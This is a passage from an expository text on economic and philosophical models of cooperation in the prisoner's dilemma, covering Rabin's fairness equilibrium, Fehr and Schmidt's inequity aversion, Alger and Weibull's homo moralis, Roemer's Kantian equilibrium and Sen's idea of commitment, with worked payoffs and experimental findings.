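If she cooperates in the standard game, he can give her 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The equitable payoff is 1.5, so the kindness of cooperating is (3 − 1.5)/3, or 1/2, and that of defecting is (0 − 1.5)/3, or −1/2. If she defects, he can give her 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The equitable payoff is then 3, and his kindness is again 1/2 if he cooperates and −1/2 if he defects.

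His utility is then

his material payoff + her kindness to him × (1 + his kindness to her)

where her kindness is what he believes it to be. If he thinks she is being kind, he gains by being kind in return. If he thinks she is being unkind, her kindness is a negative number, and he gains by being unkind. A fairness equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each player maximises this utility and both have correct beliefs about what the other is doing and expects.

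Suppose both players expect mutual cooperation. Each then believes the other's kindness is 1/2. Cooperating is worth 3 + 1/2 × 1.5, or 3.75, and defecting is worth 5 + 1/2 × 0.5, or 5.25. Both would rather defect, so mutual cooperation is not a fairness equilibrium at these payoffs.

The result changes if all the payoffs are small enough. Kindness stays the same because it is a ratio, but the material gain from defecting shrinks. If we multiply every payoff by X, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3X + 0.75, and defecting against one is worth 5X + 0.25. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when X is 1/4 or less. The last column of the table uses X = 1/5, which gives payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

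| | His utility at full size | His utility at one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.75 | 1.35 |
| He cooperates alone | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| He defects alone | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Both defect | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium whatever the size of the payoffs. Each player thinks the other is being unkind, so defecting satisfies both his wish for a higher payoff and his wish to retaliate. When the payoffs are small, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, so the game has the same two equilibria as an assurance game.

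The size of the stakes makes no difference in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number scales every term equally, so a player still needs a β of 0.4. Rabin thought it obvious that stakes matter. He expected most people to reject 10 cents out of a dollar but to accept 1 million dollars out of 10 million. The Indonesian results show that responders still rejected low offers at quite high stakes, but nobody has tested stakes of 10 million dollars.

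The figure of 1/4 is also less precise than it looks, because Rabin did not specify the unit of the material payoffs. A quarter of a point could be a cent or a thousand dollars. His theory implies that people will stop cooperating once the stakes are high enough, but it does not give the threshold.

### Why beliefs matter

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who cooperates is equally kind whether she expects cooperation or defection in return, so we could put Rabin's utilities into an ordinary payoff table, as above. We can't do this in other games, where how kind an action is depends on what the player expects the other to do. In one of his examples, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing. If she goes to the boxing expecting to meet him there, she is doing what suits them both, but if she goes expecting him to be at the opera,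 she is spoiling the evening for both of them.

He may want to join her in one case and, if he is angry enough, stay away in the other. Her action is the same both times, so payoffs that depend only on their actions cannot represent his preferences. The payoffs must also depend on what he thinks she expected.

Intentions also depend on what a person was free to do. Rabin considered a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the partner has no choice but to cooperate. Her cooperation still lets the player earn 3 or 5, but because she did not choose it, her kindness is 0, and he defects however small the stakes. A player with a β above 0.4 would cooperate, because defecting would still put him 5 points ahead of her.

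An experimenter could use this game to test which theory predicts better. Rabin's prediction is probably too strong, and he acknowledged that the psychological evidence he cited did not show intentions mattering that much. He deliberately left out concern for people who have been neither kind nor unkind, so a player in his model has no concern for a partner who had no choice.

Fairness can also make conflict worse. In Rabin's version of chicken, if both players dare, each loses 2, and if only one dares, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. A player who expects the other to dare would normally back down, but he thinks she is being unkind and can punish her by daring. If all the payoffs are less than a quarter of this size, he prefers to dare and make both lose.

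### The same offer with different alternatives

Experiments on the ultimatum game provide a more direct test of whether outcomes are all that matter. Suppose a proposer keeps 8 points and offers 2. The offer looks greedy if he could have proposed an equal split, but fairly generous if his only other option was to keep all 10. In both cases, the responder can accept, which gives her 2 points and him 8, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she should therefore make the same decision in both.

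Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, ran small ultimatum games in which the proposer had only a few options. Responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. The researchers concluded that a theory based only on how much each person receives cannot fully explain why people punish. This is a form of menu dependence in which the responder's choice depends on the proposer's options rather than the responder's own.

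A dislike of unequal outcomes still seems to play some part. In a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, some responders knew that a random device had chosen the offer. Some of them rejected unequal offers even though nobody had treated them unfairly. But responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had made the offer.

Fehr and Schmidt answered Blount's result by treating α as covering both a dislike of inequality and a wish to punish bad intentions, since people usually judge intentions by how unequal the outcome is. They accepted that α might be lower when a machine makes the offer, but expected it to stay the same across all games in which people choose deliberately. The small ultimatum games count against this, because the proposers all choose deliberately, yet responders treat an offer differently depending on whether the proposer passed up an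 equal split or passed up keeping everything. To fit the results, a theorist would have to give the same responder a different α for each set of alternatives.

Rabin's definition of kindness already takes the alternatives into account, but he designed it for games in which both players choose at once. Fehr and Schmidt point out that it leads to wrong predictions when players take turns. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even after the first has defected, but none in which the second player cooperates only if the first does. Real second movers generally cooperate only if the first player has.

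Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, presented a model that avoids this problem, in which people judge kindness by both consequences and intentions. They showed that it is consistent with the main results of the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and several others. However, theories that include intentions are harder to apply. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out partly because they wanted to study markets and large groups, which Rabin's two-person model could not handle.

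### Whether the weights predict anything

Since people differ in how much they care about fairness, a theorist could explain almost any result by assuming the right mixture of people. Fehr and Schmidt tried to avoid this by estimating the weights from the ultimatum game and applying them to other games. They estimated α from the offers responders reject and β from the offers proposers make.

| Share of people | α | Smallest offer accepted out of 10 |
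|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Any |
| 30% | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.4 |

About 40 percent of proposers offer half, which implies a β above 1/2. Fehr and Schmidt gave these people a β of 0.6 and assumed they were the same people who had an α of 1 or 4.

In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, groups of four could contribute to a common fund. Each point contributed returned 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained. In one version, members could also pay about 0.2 of a point to take a point from someone else. If all members were selfish, none would contribute or punish. But a contributor who hates being behind may pay to punish a free-rider because this narrows the gap between them. The threat of punishment can then make even selfish members contribute.

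With the weights from the ultimatum game, only about 3 percent of groups would consist entirely of people with a high β, so contributions should collapse without punishment. Across many experiments without punishment, 73 percent of people gave nothing in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that, with punishment, 61 percent of groups would include enough people willing to enforce cooperation. In the experiment with punishment, about 80 percent of people contributed everything. Narrow self-interest predicts no difference between the two versions, so the theory improves on it.

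But the figure of 61 percent depends on choices that the ultimatum game doesn't settle. An offer of half shows only that β is above 0.5. In the game with punishment, the calculation requires the enforcers to have a β of at least 0.6, which is exactly the value Fehr and Schmidt chose. If they had chosen 0.55, which fits the ultimatum offers just as well, nobody would have met the condition. The ultimatum results also could not show whether the people who offer half are the ones who reject low offers, because proposers and responders were different people. Fehr and Schmidt thought other evidence suggested that α and β tend to rise together, but their calculation assumed a perfect match. They admitted that this was not fully realistic and called the test crude.

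Binmore and the economist Avner Shaked later argued that Fehr and Schmidt had fitted the theory to the data too loosely to claim that it predicted them. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism. Their original paper had already suggested a stricter test, in which each person's weights are estimated in one game and used to predict what the same person does in another. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did this in 2011 with four games, including the ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma played in sequence. They found that inequity aversion predicted the group's overall behaviour reasonably well, but individuals' behaviour less well. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to explain why a particular person cooperated, because a theory can get the average right when its errors about different people cancel out.

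The fitted weights also predict too little cooperation in the standard game. Only the 40 percent of people with a β of 0.6 would ever cooperate in a single simultaneous round, and only if they were at least 86 percent sure that their partner would too. If they knew that only 40 percent of people were like them, none of them would cooperate. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, about half of the people who played once cooperated.

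Fehr and Schmidt could reply that they meant to explain how people behave after some practice, and that beginners may be too optimistic about each other. In one experiment, people cooperated more when the experimenter called the prisoner's dilemma a "community game" than when he called it a "Wall Street game". They argue that the name changed what people expected of others, not their preferences. This is plausible, but it lets theorists adjust expectations as well as preferences to fit the results. To test the explanation, an experimenter would have to ask the players what they expect before they choose. A player who cooperates while expecting his partner to defect would contradict the theory, whatever his α and β.

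### Whether a responder gains by rejecting

Sen would also ask whether these utilities measure welfare or only describe choices. A responder with an α of 1 gets a utility of −4 from accepting 2 points out of 10, and 0 from rejecting them. If utility is welfare, she is better off with nothing. That may be true of someone who would be miserable about the proposer's 8 points. But another responder might be glad to have the 2 points and reject them anyway, because she thinks nobody should get away with such an offer. In Sen's terms she acts from commitment, yet the formula gives her the same α as the first responder. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model does not explain why the weights are positive.

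Rabin intended his utilities to measure welfare. He thought economists should care whether people leave an exchange feeling well treated, as well as how much money they leave with. This is why he included the "1 +" in his formula. He could have left it out and simply multiplied the two players' kindness together without changing any player's choices. But when both players defect in the standard game, each receives one point, and the simpler formula gives each a utility of 1.25, which means revenge leaves them better off than the point alone would. Rabin's formula gives each 0.75, because they remain bitter even after taking revenge.

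Rabin preferred his version because he thought taking revenge only partly makes up for being badly treated. He may be right, but he could not have learned this from the players' choices, because they are the same under both formulas. His version also has an odd consequence, which the economist Lones Smith pointed out to him. A player who is mean to his partner becomes happier the nicer she is to him, even apart from what he earns. Rabin thought such a player would more likely feel guilty.

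## Kantian morality as a preference

Some players may cooperate because they think they ought to, rather than to reduce inequality or repay kindness. The phrase "categorical altruism" has no settled use, but it fits people who help or cooperate out of a sense of duty, whatever they gain or feel.

The term "categorical" comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person wants, unlike a hypothetical imperative such as "save money if you want a comfortable old age", which applies only to people who want a comfortable old age. Kant's best-known version is that you should act only on a principle that you could want everyone to follow.

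### Duty, inclination and reason

Kant compared a naturally sympathetic person, who gets satisfaction from helping others, with a cold-hearted philanthropist, who helps purely because it is his duty. Pandit explains that both do their duty, but Kant saw moral value only in the philanthropist's help. We can reject that judgement and still accept that their motives differ. The philanthropist resembles Sen's committed player.

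The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that reason itself requires altruism. An egoist may see a reason to help people he loves or finds useful, but not anyone else. As Di Maio (2023) explains in *Charity and Altruism*, Nagel replied that a rational person must be able to see himself impersonally, as one person among others like him. From that point of view, other people's needs give him reasons to act just as his own do, and in some circumstances he is irrational if he doesn't help.

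Suppose a player's partner has cooperated. If he defects, he gains 2 points and she loses 3. Described impersonally, one person makes another lose 3 points in order to gain 2, which is hard to justify without mentioning which of them he is. An egoist can reply that his partner is as real as he is, but that he still cares more about himself, and that this is not a contradiction. To answer him, Nagel must also claim that a good reason has to hold from the impersonal point of view, and the egoist denies this claim.

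In *Another Look at Altruism*, Michael Abraham, a rabbi who writes about philosophy, comes close to defining categorical altruism when he describes people who vote or pay their taxes simply because it is right. He thinks one person's vote or payment has no effect, so nobody benefits from it, and he admits that this is not altruism in the everyday sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, too, altruism in the usual sense requires wanting to benefit someone for that person's sake. The difference matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always benefits the partner.

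Abraham accepts that people maximise their utility, as long as utility includes the values they realise as well as the satisfaction they get. But this account predicts nothing unless the theorist decides beforehand how much weight to give a duty.

### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a formula that does this. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, described a person who cares about his own payoff and also about what it would be if the other player acted as he does. His utility is

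(1 − k) × his actual payoff + k × his payoff if the other player did the same

The weight k, called the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. A person with k = 0 is selfish, while a person with k = 1, called *homo kantiensis*, does whatever would be best if everyone did it. Researchers have since fine-tuned language models on this formula. The table applies the formula to the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

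| | His utility | k = 0 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| He cooperates alone | 3k | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| He defects alone | 5 − 4k | 5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If his partner defects, he gets 3k by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he should cooperate if k is at least 1/3. If she cooperates, he gets 3 by cooperating. If he defects, his payoff of 5 has a weight of 1 − k and the payoff of 1 he would get if both defected has a weight of k, so he gets 5(1 − k) + k = 5 − 4k. He should cooperate if k is at least 1/2.

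When k is between 1/3 and 1/2, he is playing chicken, as Becker's altruist is when his weight is between 1/4 and 2/3. So no value of k makes him cooperate only with cooperators in this game, though some values would if the payoffs were different. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4.5 instead of 3, a player with k between 1/8 and 2/9 would do whatever his partner did.

Becker's altruist cares about what his partner receives. *Homo moralis* considers only his own payoffs: the one he actually gets and the one he would get if his partner acted as he does. An experimenter could tell them apart by raising the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 9 and telling each player that his partner has defected. Cooperating would now give the partner 9 points, so the weight the altruist must put on his partner's payoff in order to cooperate falls from 1/4 to 1/8. *Homo moralis* still needs a k of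 1/3, because he considers the 3 points he would get if they both cooperated, and that payoff hasn't changed.

These thresholds assume that a player must either cooperate or defect. Alger and Weibull also let him leave the choice to chance. If k is 0.6 and he knows that his partner will cooperate, his best choice is to cooperate with probability 5/6. This is worth about 3.02 to him, compared with 3 for certain cooperation and 2.6 for certain defection. If both players defected occasionally, each would sometimes get 5 by defecting while the other cooperated, so occasional defection does less harm as a general rule than its frequency suggests.

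*Homo moralis* can rank a gamble above both of its possible outcomes, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions rule out. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that his preferences generally violate those conditions. If players can randomize, two players with the same k both defect for certain when k is 1/4 or less and both cooperate for certain when it is 2/3 or more, the same thresholds as for Becker's altruist. Between those thresholds, each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 2/3 when k is 1/2.

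### How evolution could favour it

Alger and Weibull derived the formula from a model rather than choosing it to fit experiments. In the model, people meet in pairs and act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many offspring they leave. They can't see a partner's preferences and know only how common each type of preference is among those they meet.

The result depends on how often people meet others of their own type, which Alger and Weibull measure with an index of assortativity. The index is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

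Suppose, for example, that siblings each take after either parent with equal probability. If a boy has inherited a rare type from one parent, his sister has a one in two chance of having inherited it from the same parent, so the index is 1/2. Values can also spread by teaching and imitation, and people tend to meet others from the same area, school or religion.

If everyone defects, each gets 1. A few newcomers who always cooperate get 3 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise, so they average 3 times the index and do better than the defectors if the index is above 1/3. If everyone cooperates instead, each gets 3. A few defectors then average 5 minus 4 times the index, so they do worse than the cooperators if the index is above 1/2. These are the same thresholds as for k.

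This is because a rare newcomer's average payoff has the same form as the utility of *homo moralis*, with the index in place of k. A person whose k equals the index therefore already chooses the act that would earn a newcomer the most. Alger and Weibull prove that, under certain technical conditions, a population of such people resists any rare type that acts differently. They also prove that populations that act in other ways are usually open to invasion.

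But the proof concerns how people act. A newcomer who makes the same choices out of affection or a habit of cooperating, rather than a sense of duty, earns the same payoff, so this kind of selection would not eliminate him.

Selection in Alger and Weibull's models also favours selfishness when people meet completely at random. Salahshour and Couzin got cooperation in their model by letting players know how altruistic their partners were. Alger and Weibull show that people don't need this knowledge if they meet their own type often enough, but strangers on a website probably don't meet their own type that often. To explain why such strangers cooperate, we would again have to assume that they apply to each other a morality they acquired among neighbours. Alger and Weibull (2016) describe the environments in their models as "starkly simplified".

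### Roemer's Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer instead models Kantian behaviour by keeping players' preferences the same and changing how they choose. In his Kantian equilibrium, no player would prefer that everyone changed their actions in the same way, whereas in a Nash equilibrium no player would gain by changing their own action alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of Roemer's players compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

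The idea is especially useful when people choose how much of something to do. Suppose two crews fish the same lake, and each crew's catch per hour is 12 minus the total hours that both spend fishing. If each crew chooses its best response to the other, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16. Each would prefer that both fished a quarter less, because each would then fish for 3 hours and catch 18. At 3 hours each, neither crew would want both to change their hours by the same proportion, so this is a Kantian equilibrium.

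A crew that fished for 4.5 hours while the other kept to 3 would catch 20.25. Roemer's crew would still like the larger catch but doesn't choose its hours by asking how to get it. *Homo kantiensis* prefers fishing for 3 hours to fishing for 4.5. Both fish for 3 hours, but Roemer's account separates what the crew wants from how it decides. Shaviro (2019) gives climate change as a case where asking what is best for oneself leads to disaster.

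The connection with Kant is loose, as Roemer recognised. Kant asked whether a person could will his principle as a universal law, while Roemer asks which action, if everyone took it, would give each player the highest payoff. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, notes that other theorists, including advocates of team reasoning, recommended the same choices for different reasons. In team reasoning, players ask "what should we do?"

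### The charge of magical thinking

The social theorist Jon Elster argued that Kantian optimisation is rooted in magical thinking. A player who cooperates because 3 is better than 1 seems to believe that his choice will make his partner cooperate too, but she chooses without knowing what he does. Istrate reports that another critic, Frank, called this "voodoo causation".

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, avoided the charge of magical thinking by assuming that both players reason perfectly. If a symmetrical game has one logical answer, both will reach it, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and each player should choose the better one. But a player must be sure that his partner reasons exactly as he does, and someone who has just met a stranger online cannot be sure of that.

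Hammond (2008) described "quasi-magical" thinkers, who act as if their own choice affected whether others cooperate, without believing that it does. He showed that this thinking can sustain cooperation even when each player would get more by defecting. Istrate argues that such reasoning is worth studying because people do reason this way, whether or not they should. He cites experiments in which people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it.

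A better answer is that the Kantian question can be a thought experiment for finding out whether an act is right, rather than a prediction. Abraham uses it this way and denies that other people will copy him. A player who does the same makes no mistake about causes, but he still needs a reason to act on what he finds, such as a wish to do what is right. Roemer's definition of equilibrium doesn't provide one.

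We could distinguish these players by telling each of them that his partner has already defected. A player who had cooperated in the hope that she would do the same now has no reason to, but one who thinks he is required to cooperate whatever she does will still cooperate.

### Finding the best common action

Kantian reasoning is easy in a game with two options, but Istrate shows that it becomes difficult in larger games. Sometimes no single action is best for everyone to take. In a puzzle of Hofstadter's, twenty people can each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only by being the sole sender. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if nobody does. The best common rule is for each person to send their name with a probability of 1/20, which produces a winner about 38 percent of the time.

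Calculating the best random rule can be very hard even with two players. Istrate (2021) proved this in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* by connecting the task to the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Suppose each player names someone in the network, and both get 1 point if the two people named are different and know each other. If the largest such group has four members, the best common rule is to pick one of the four at random, which earns an average of 3/4 of a point. A method for finding the highest average would therefore also give the size of the largest group. Finding that size is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

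Players can also fail to coordinate when several actions are equally good. In one of Istrate's games, two players do equally well if both choose C or both choose E, but if one chooses C and the other E, they get 1 and 2, less than in any other outcome. He proved that the loss grows quickly with the number of players and options. If three players each pick at random from ten equally good actions, they may get as little as a hundredth of what they could have had.

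Players can even do better by acting differently. In another of his games, two players get 10 each if both choose the first option and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, one gets 100 and the other 200. They would do best to let a coin toss that both can see decide who chooses which option, for an average of 150 each. Both players would then follow the same rule but take different actions. So the result of a Kantian test depends on whether we apply it to an action, such as "choose the first option", or to a rule, such as "follow the coin". Istrate extended the idea to rules of this kind, but doubts that any general version would be practical.

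### Estimates of the Kantian weight

Experimenters have tested whether *homo moralis* explains behaviour better than altruism or a dislike of inequality does. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners’ dilemma*, analysed the choices of 96 students in Zurich. Each student decided what to do as first mover, and as second mover if the first mover cooperated or defected. Students also estimated how likely other second movers were to cooperate in each case, and earned more for accurate estimates. A die roll determined which decisions counted for payment.

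As second movers, 45 students always defected, 36 cooperated only if the first mover had cooperated, 9 always cooperated, and 6 did the opposite of the first mover. The researchers then counted how many students each theory could explain in both roles, given what those students expected others to do.

| Theory | Weights to fit | Students whose choices it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | None | 28% |
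| Altruism | 1 | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% |
| Concern for both payoffs, depending on who is ahead | 2 | 82% |
| The same, with reciprocity added | 3 | 83% |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 83% |

*Homo moralis* explains 83 percent of the 96 students, which is good for a theory with only one weight. Since 60 of the students were not conditional cooperators, it must have explained at least about 20 of the 36 who were. With the payoffs in this experiment, a degree of morality can therefore make someone cooperate only with cooperators.

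But a theory can explain many choices by ruling out very few. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of possible behaviour that each theory allowed, and compared the theories by a standard statistical method. Across eight such comparisons, the two theories in which people care about both payoffs were among the best, though *homo moralis* or inequity aversion beat them in some. *Homo moralis* has respectable support from the experiment, but it did not clearly outperform the other theories.

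The students' expectations also bear on the charge of magical thinking. Those who cooperated only with cooperators thought that 67 percent of others would repay cooperation, while those who always defected thought that 35 percent would. The true figure was 47 percent. Some cooperators may have been thinking quasi-magically, as Hammond described. But a person who knows little about strangers may also use himself as evidence of what people are like, which doesn't require magical thinking.

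Only 7 of the 96 students chose to cooperate in all three decisions, regardless of what their partner did, and even they may have acted from concern for their partner. Some of the conditional cooperators, however, may have been following a duty to repay kindness, which would also be a kind of categorical duty.

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) later estimated Kantian morality and concern for payoffs together in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*. They had people play several social dilemmas and fitted weights for these motives both to individuals and to the whole group. Two types described the participants well, one combining Kantian morality with a dislike of inequality and the other combining it with spite.

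In the published version, van Leeuwen and Alger instead describe two or three types, all with a Kantian concern, who also dislike being ahead, being behind, or both. The exact division into types is therefore uncertain, but every type in both versions has some Kantian concern. If this is right, few people are only Kantian or only averse to inequality, and researchers who test only one motive may attribute the effects of another to it.

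### Whether a duty can have a price

Kant thought that no amount of personal gain could justify breaking a duty. In Alger and Weibull's formula, a large enough gain outweighs duty unless k is 1. A player with a k of 0.55 who must either cooperate or defect will cooperate with a cooperator if exploiting her would pay 5, but will defect if it would pay more than about 5.44. Multiplying all four payoffs by a million would not change his choice, however, because it depends only on how large the payoffs are relative to one another.

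*Homo kantiensis* cannot be swayed in this way, but he isn't quite Kant's dutiful person, because he chooses the act that would give the highest payoff if everyone did it. If mutual defection gave each player 3 and mutual cooperation gave each 1, he would defect even if he had promised to cooperate.

Someone who would defect for a large enough gain may still believe that he ought to cooperate whatever the temptation. His moral judgement would then correspond to a k of 1 and his choices to a k of 0.55. Alger and Weibull describe *homo moralis* as torn between selfishness and morality, which suggests that k measures how far morality influences what he does, not necessarily what he thinks morality requires.

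The formula does well on Sen's question of what a theory rules out, provided each person's k stays the same across games. It then rules out cooperating only with cooperators in the standard game, and changing one's choice in any game when all the stakes rise together.

The formula is less reliable as a guide to welfare or motive. A player with a k of 0.55 gets a utility of 1.65 from cooperating alone, compared with 1 from mutual defection. If utility meant welfare, he would be better off being exploited and earning nothing than earning a point from mutual defection. Kant's philanthropist gets no such comfort from doing his duty. Alger and Weibull avoid this mistake by using utility only to predict conduct and measuring evolutionary success in material payoffs. But because they call k a degree of morality, readers can easily mistake it for a measure of motive, when the same k could describe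 somebody who cooperates for another reason.

Sen's remaining question is whether anyone has measured the weight separately from the conduct it explains. Miettinen and colleagues measured the students' expectations separately, so they could not explain away an awkward choice by assuming that the student expected something unusual. But they inferred k itself from the choices, as van Leeuwen and Alger did with their Kantian weights. A researcher could ask people to judge unrelated acts, such as taking a flower from a public garden, and note who asks what would happen if everyone did it. If those people also had a higher k in the prisoner's dilemma, that would be some evidence that k measures a kind of moral reasoning. Another test would be whether k is higher in communities where people mostly deal with others who share their values or ancestry, as the evolutionary theory implies.

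## Cooperation that goes against one's own preferences

Most of these theories change what the cooperator wants, so that he no longer ranks exploiting his partner first. Sen suggested, more radically, that a player may want the 5 as much as any selfish player does, know exactly what game he is in, and cooperate anyway.

### Acting on a ranking that is not one's own

In his 1974 essay "Choice, Orderings and Morality", Sen asked what would happen if players with the usual preferences acted as if they had different ones. The table shows three ways a player might rank the outcomes.

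| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | He defects alone | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Second | Both cooperate | He defects alone | He cooperates alone |
| Third | Both defect | Both defect | He defects alone |
| Worst | He cooperates alone | He cooperates alone | Both defect |

The first ranking follows a player's own points: 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both players act on it, each gets 1. If both act on the other-regarding ranking, each cooperates whatever the other does, and each gets 3. They also get 3 each if both act on the assurance ranking and trust each other. So two players who care only about their own points both get more if they both act as if they cared about something else.

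Sen compared such rankings using a meta-ranking, which is a ranking of the rankings themselves. A moral code might place the other-regarding ranking first, assurance second and the prisoner's dilemma last. A more cautious person might put assurance first, because nobody can exploit him if he defects whenever he expects his partner to. Someone can therefore approve of a ranking he doesn't have, as a smoker may wish he disliked cigarettes. But we cannot tell from a meta-ranking which ranking a person will act on. Cudd notes in *Commitment as Motivation* that Sen called the idea a structure, not a theory.

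It also doesn't explain why a player should act on a ranking he doesn't have. Cudd answers that it is rational because he does better, by his own preferences, than he would by acting on them. The two players do better if both act on the other-regarding ranking than if neither does, but each would do better still by acting on his or her real preferences, whatever the other does. If his partner acts on the other-regarding ranking, he gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by acting on his real preferences. If she acts on her real preferences, he gets 0 by acting on the other-regarding ranking and 1 by acting on his real preferences, so the choice between rankings is another prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs.

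Cudd mentions a referee's comparison with the paradox of hedonism, the idea that people become happiest by not aiming at happiness. The comparison is imperfect because a hedonist who takes up gardening and forgets about happiness may become happier whatever his neighbours do, whereas a player who forgets about his points gains only if his partner does the same.

### Whether anyone can act on another person's goal

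In the 1980s, Sen separated three assumptions that economists often combine when they call people self-interested. "Self-centred welfare" means that a person's welfare depends only on his own consumption. "Self-welfare goal" means that his only goal is his own welfare. "Self-goal choice" means that he always acts to achieve his own goals, whatever they are.

Suppose three players each cooperate with a partner who has cooperated. Ann is delighted that her partner gets 3 points, so her welfare is not self-centred. Ben gets no pleasure from his partner's points but wants her to have them, so his own welfare is not his only goal. Carl wants the 5 points he would get by defecting and has no wish to benefit his partner, yet he cooperates because that is what the two of them ought to do. Only Carl violates self-goal choice, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can act as he does.

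Sen argued in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that Becker and others had broadened what counts as self-interest but still treated rationality as the pursuit of self-interest alone. In Sen's view, a person can have good reason to follow a rule that goes beyond all his own goals, even if those goals include other people's welfare.

Pettit doubted that commitment could be as different as Sen claimed. He distinguished commitments that modify a person's goals from commitments that displace them. If thinking about his partner makes Carl want both of them to get 3, his goals have changed, and he cooperates to achieve the new one. Pettit had no difficulty with this kind of commitment. But if Carl still wants only the 5 and acts on someone else's goal, it is hard to see why the act is his. The same problem arose with acting directly on another person's desire. As Cudd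 puts it, there would be something robotic or slavish about a person who didn't pursue his own goals.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen replied with an example from a flight. You are enjoying the sun in a window seat when your neighbour asks you to pull down the blind so that he can see his computer game. You think the game is silly and would rather have the sun, but you pull down the blind. On Sen's account, you recognise that other people have goals too, and you follow a rule of decent behaviour that leaves room for them. He thought it would be odd to conclude that you now share your neighbour's goal of playing the game.

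Pettit can say that you did have a goal of your own, which was to be considerate. But if whatever moves a person counts as his goal, self-goal choice becomes true by definition, much as "people act on their own desires" did. Pettit avoids definitional egoism because he does not call such goals selfish, but on his view we can no longer distinguish Ben, who wants his partner to have the points, from Carl, who doesn't.

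### Widening the word "preference"

Hausman proposes keeping the standard theory and being clearer about what a preference is. He defines it as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that covers everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Carl likes 5 points better than 3, but he also thinks he ought to cooperate. If duty matters more to him, he prefers cooperating, all things considered.

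Hausman's view differs from definitional egoism because he doesn't assume that what Carl prefers is good for him. It also differs from Binmore's approach because Hausman regards a preference as a state of mind that, together with beliefs, explains choices, not as a record of the choices. Sen's distinctions would still be useful, but economists would apply them one step earlier, to explain how people form their preferences.

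Hausman's approach lets game theorists keep a single ranking for each player, but it means Carl is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Once we include his sense of duty, exploiting his partner might be worth 2 to him instead of 5, and he is playing an assurance game. On this view, people can cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma only by mistake or by failing to do what they prefer. Hausman can accept this, but he needs evidence other than Carl's cooperation that the payoff is 2.

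### Shared identity

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that when people act from commitment, they aren't trying to satisfy preferences at all. She thought Sen had described such action without explaining why it is rational. Her explanation was that the principles it is rational for a person to act on depend on who they take themselves to be.

A player who sees himself as an isolated individual chooses the act that will bring him the most, so he defects. When two players see themselves as members of a group, they can act only on reasons that the whole group could accept. They could not accept mutual defection, because both would do better by cooperating. Nor could they accept one exploiting the other, because the victim would have no reason to agree. They could accept mutual cooperation, so each cooperates, although each would still get more points by defecting.

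Anderson's account explains why Carl's act is rational, but only if he shares an identity with his partner. Anonymous players on Mechanical Turk knew almost nothing about each other, yet about half of them cooperated. Perhaps being participants in the same experiment, or being human, is enough to give them a shared identity. But a theorist who can choose the group after seeing the result can explain defection just as easily, by saying that the players didn't identify with each other.

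A shared identity can also harm outsiders. The economist Kaushik Basu has argued that a cooperative spirit within a group can help the group prosper and also help it oppress others.

### Sen's reply and the rules people set themselves

According to Cudd, Sen replied in 2001 that Anderson had misunderstood how broadly the idea of maximising could apply, and suggested that it could cover even commitments that displace a person's goals. Yet in 1986 he had written that reflective choice need not maximise any particular thing. On that earlier account, a choice is rational if the person would not reject it after thinking it over. Cudd concludes that Sen did hold the more radical view that no maximising theory explains such commitments.

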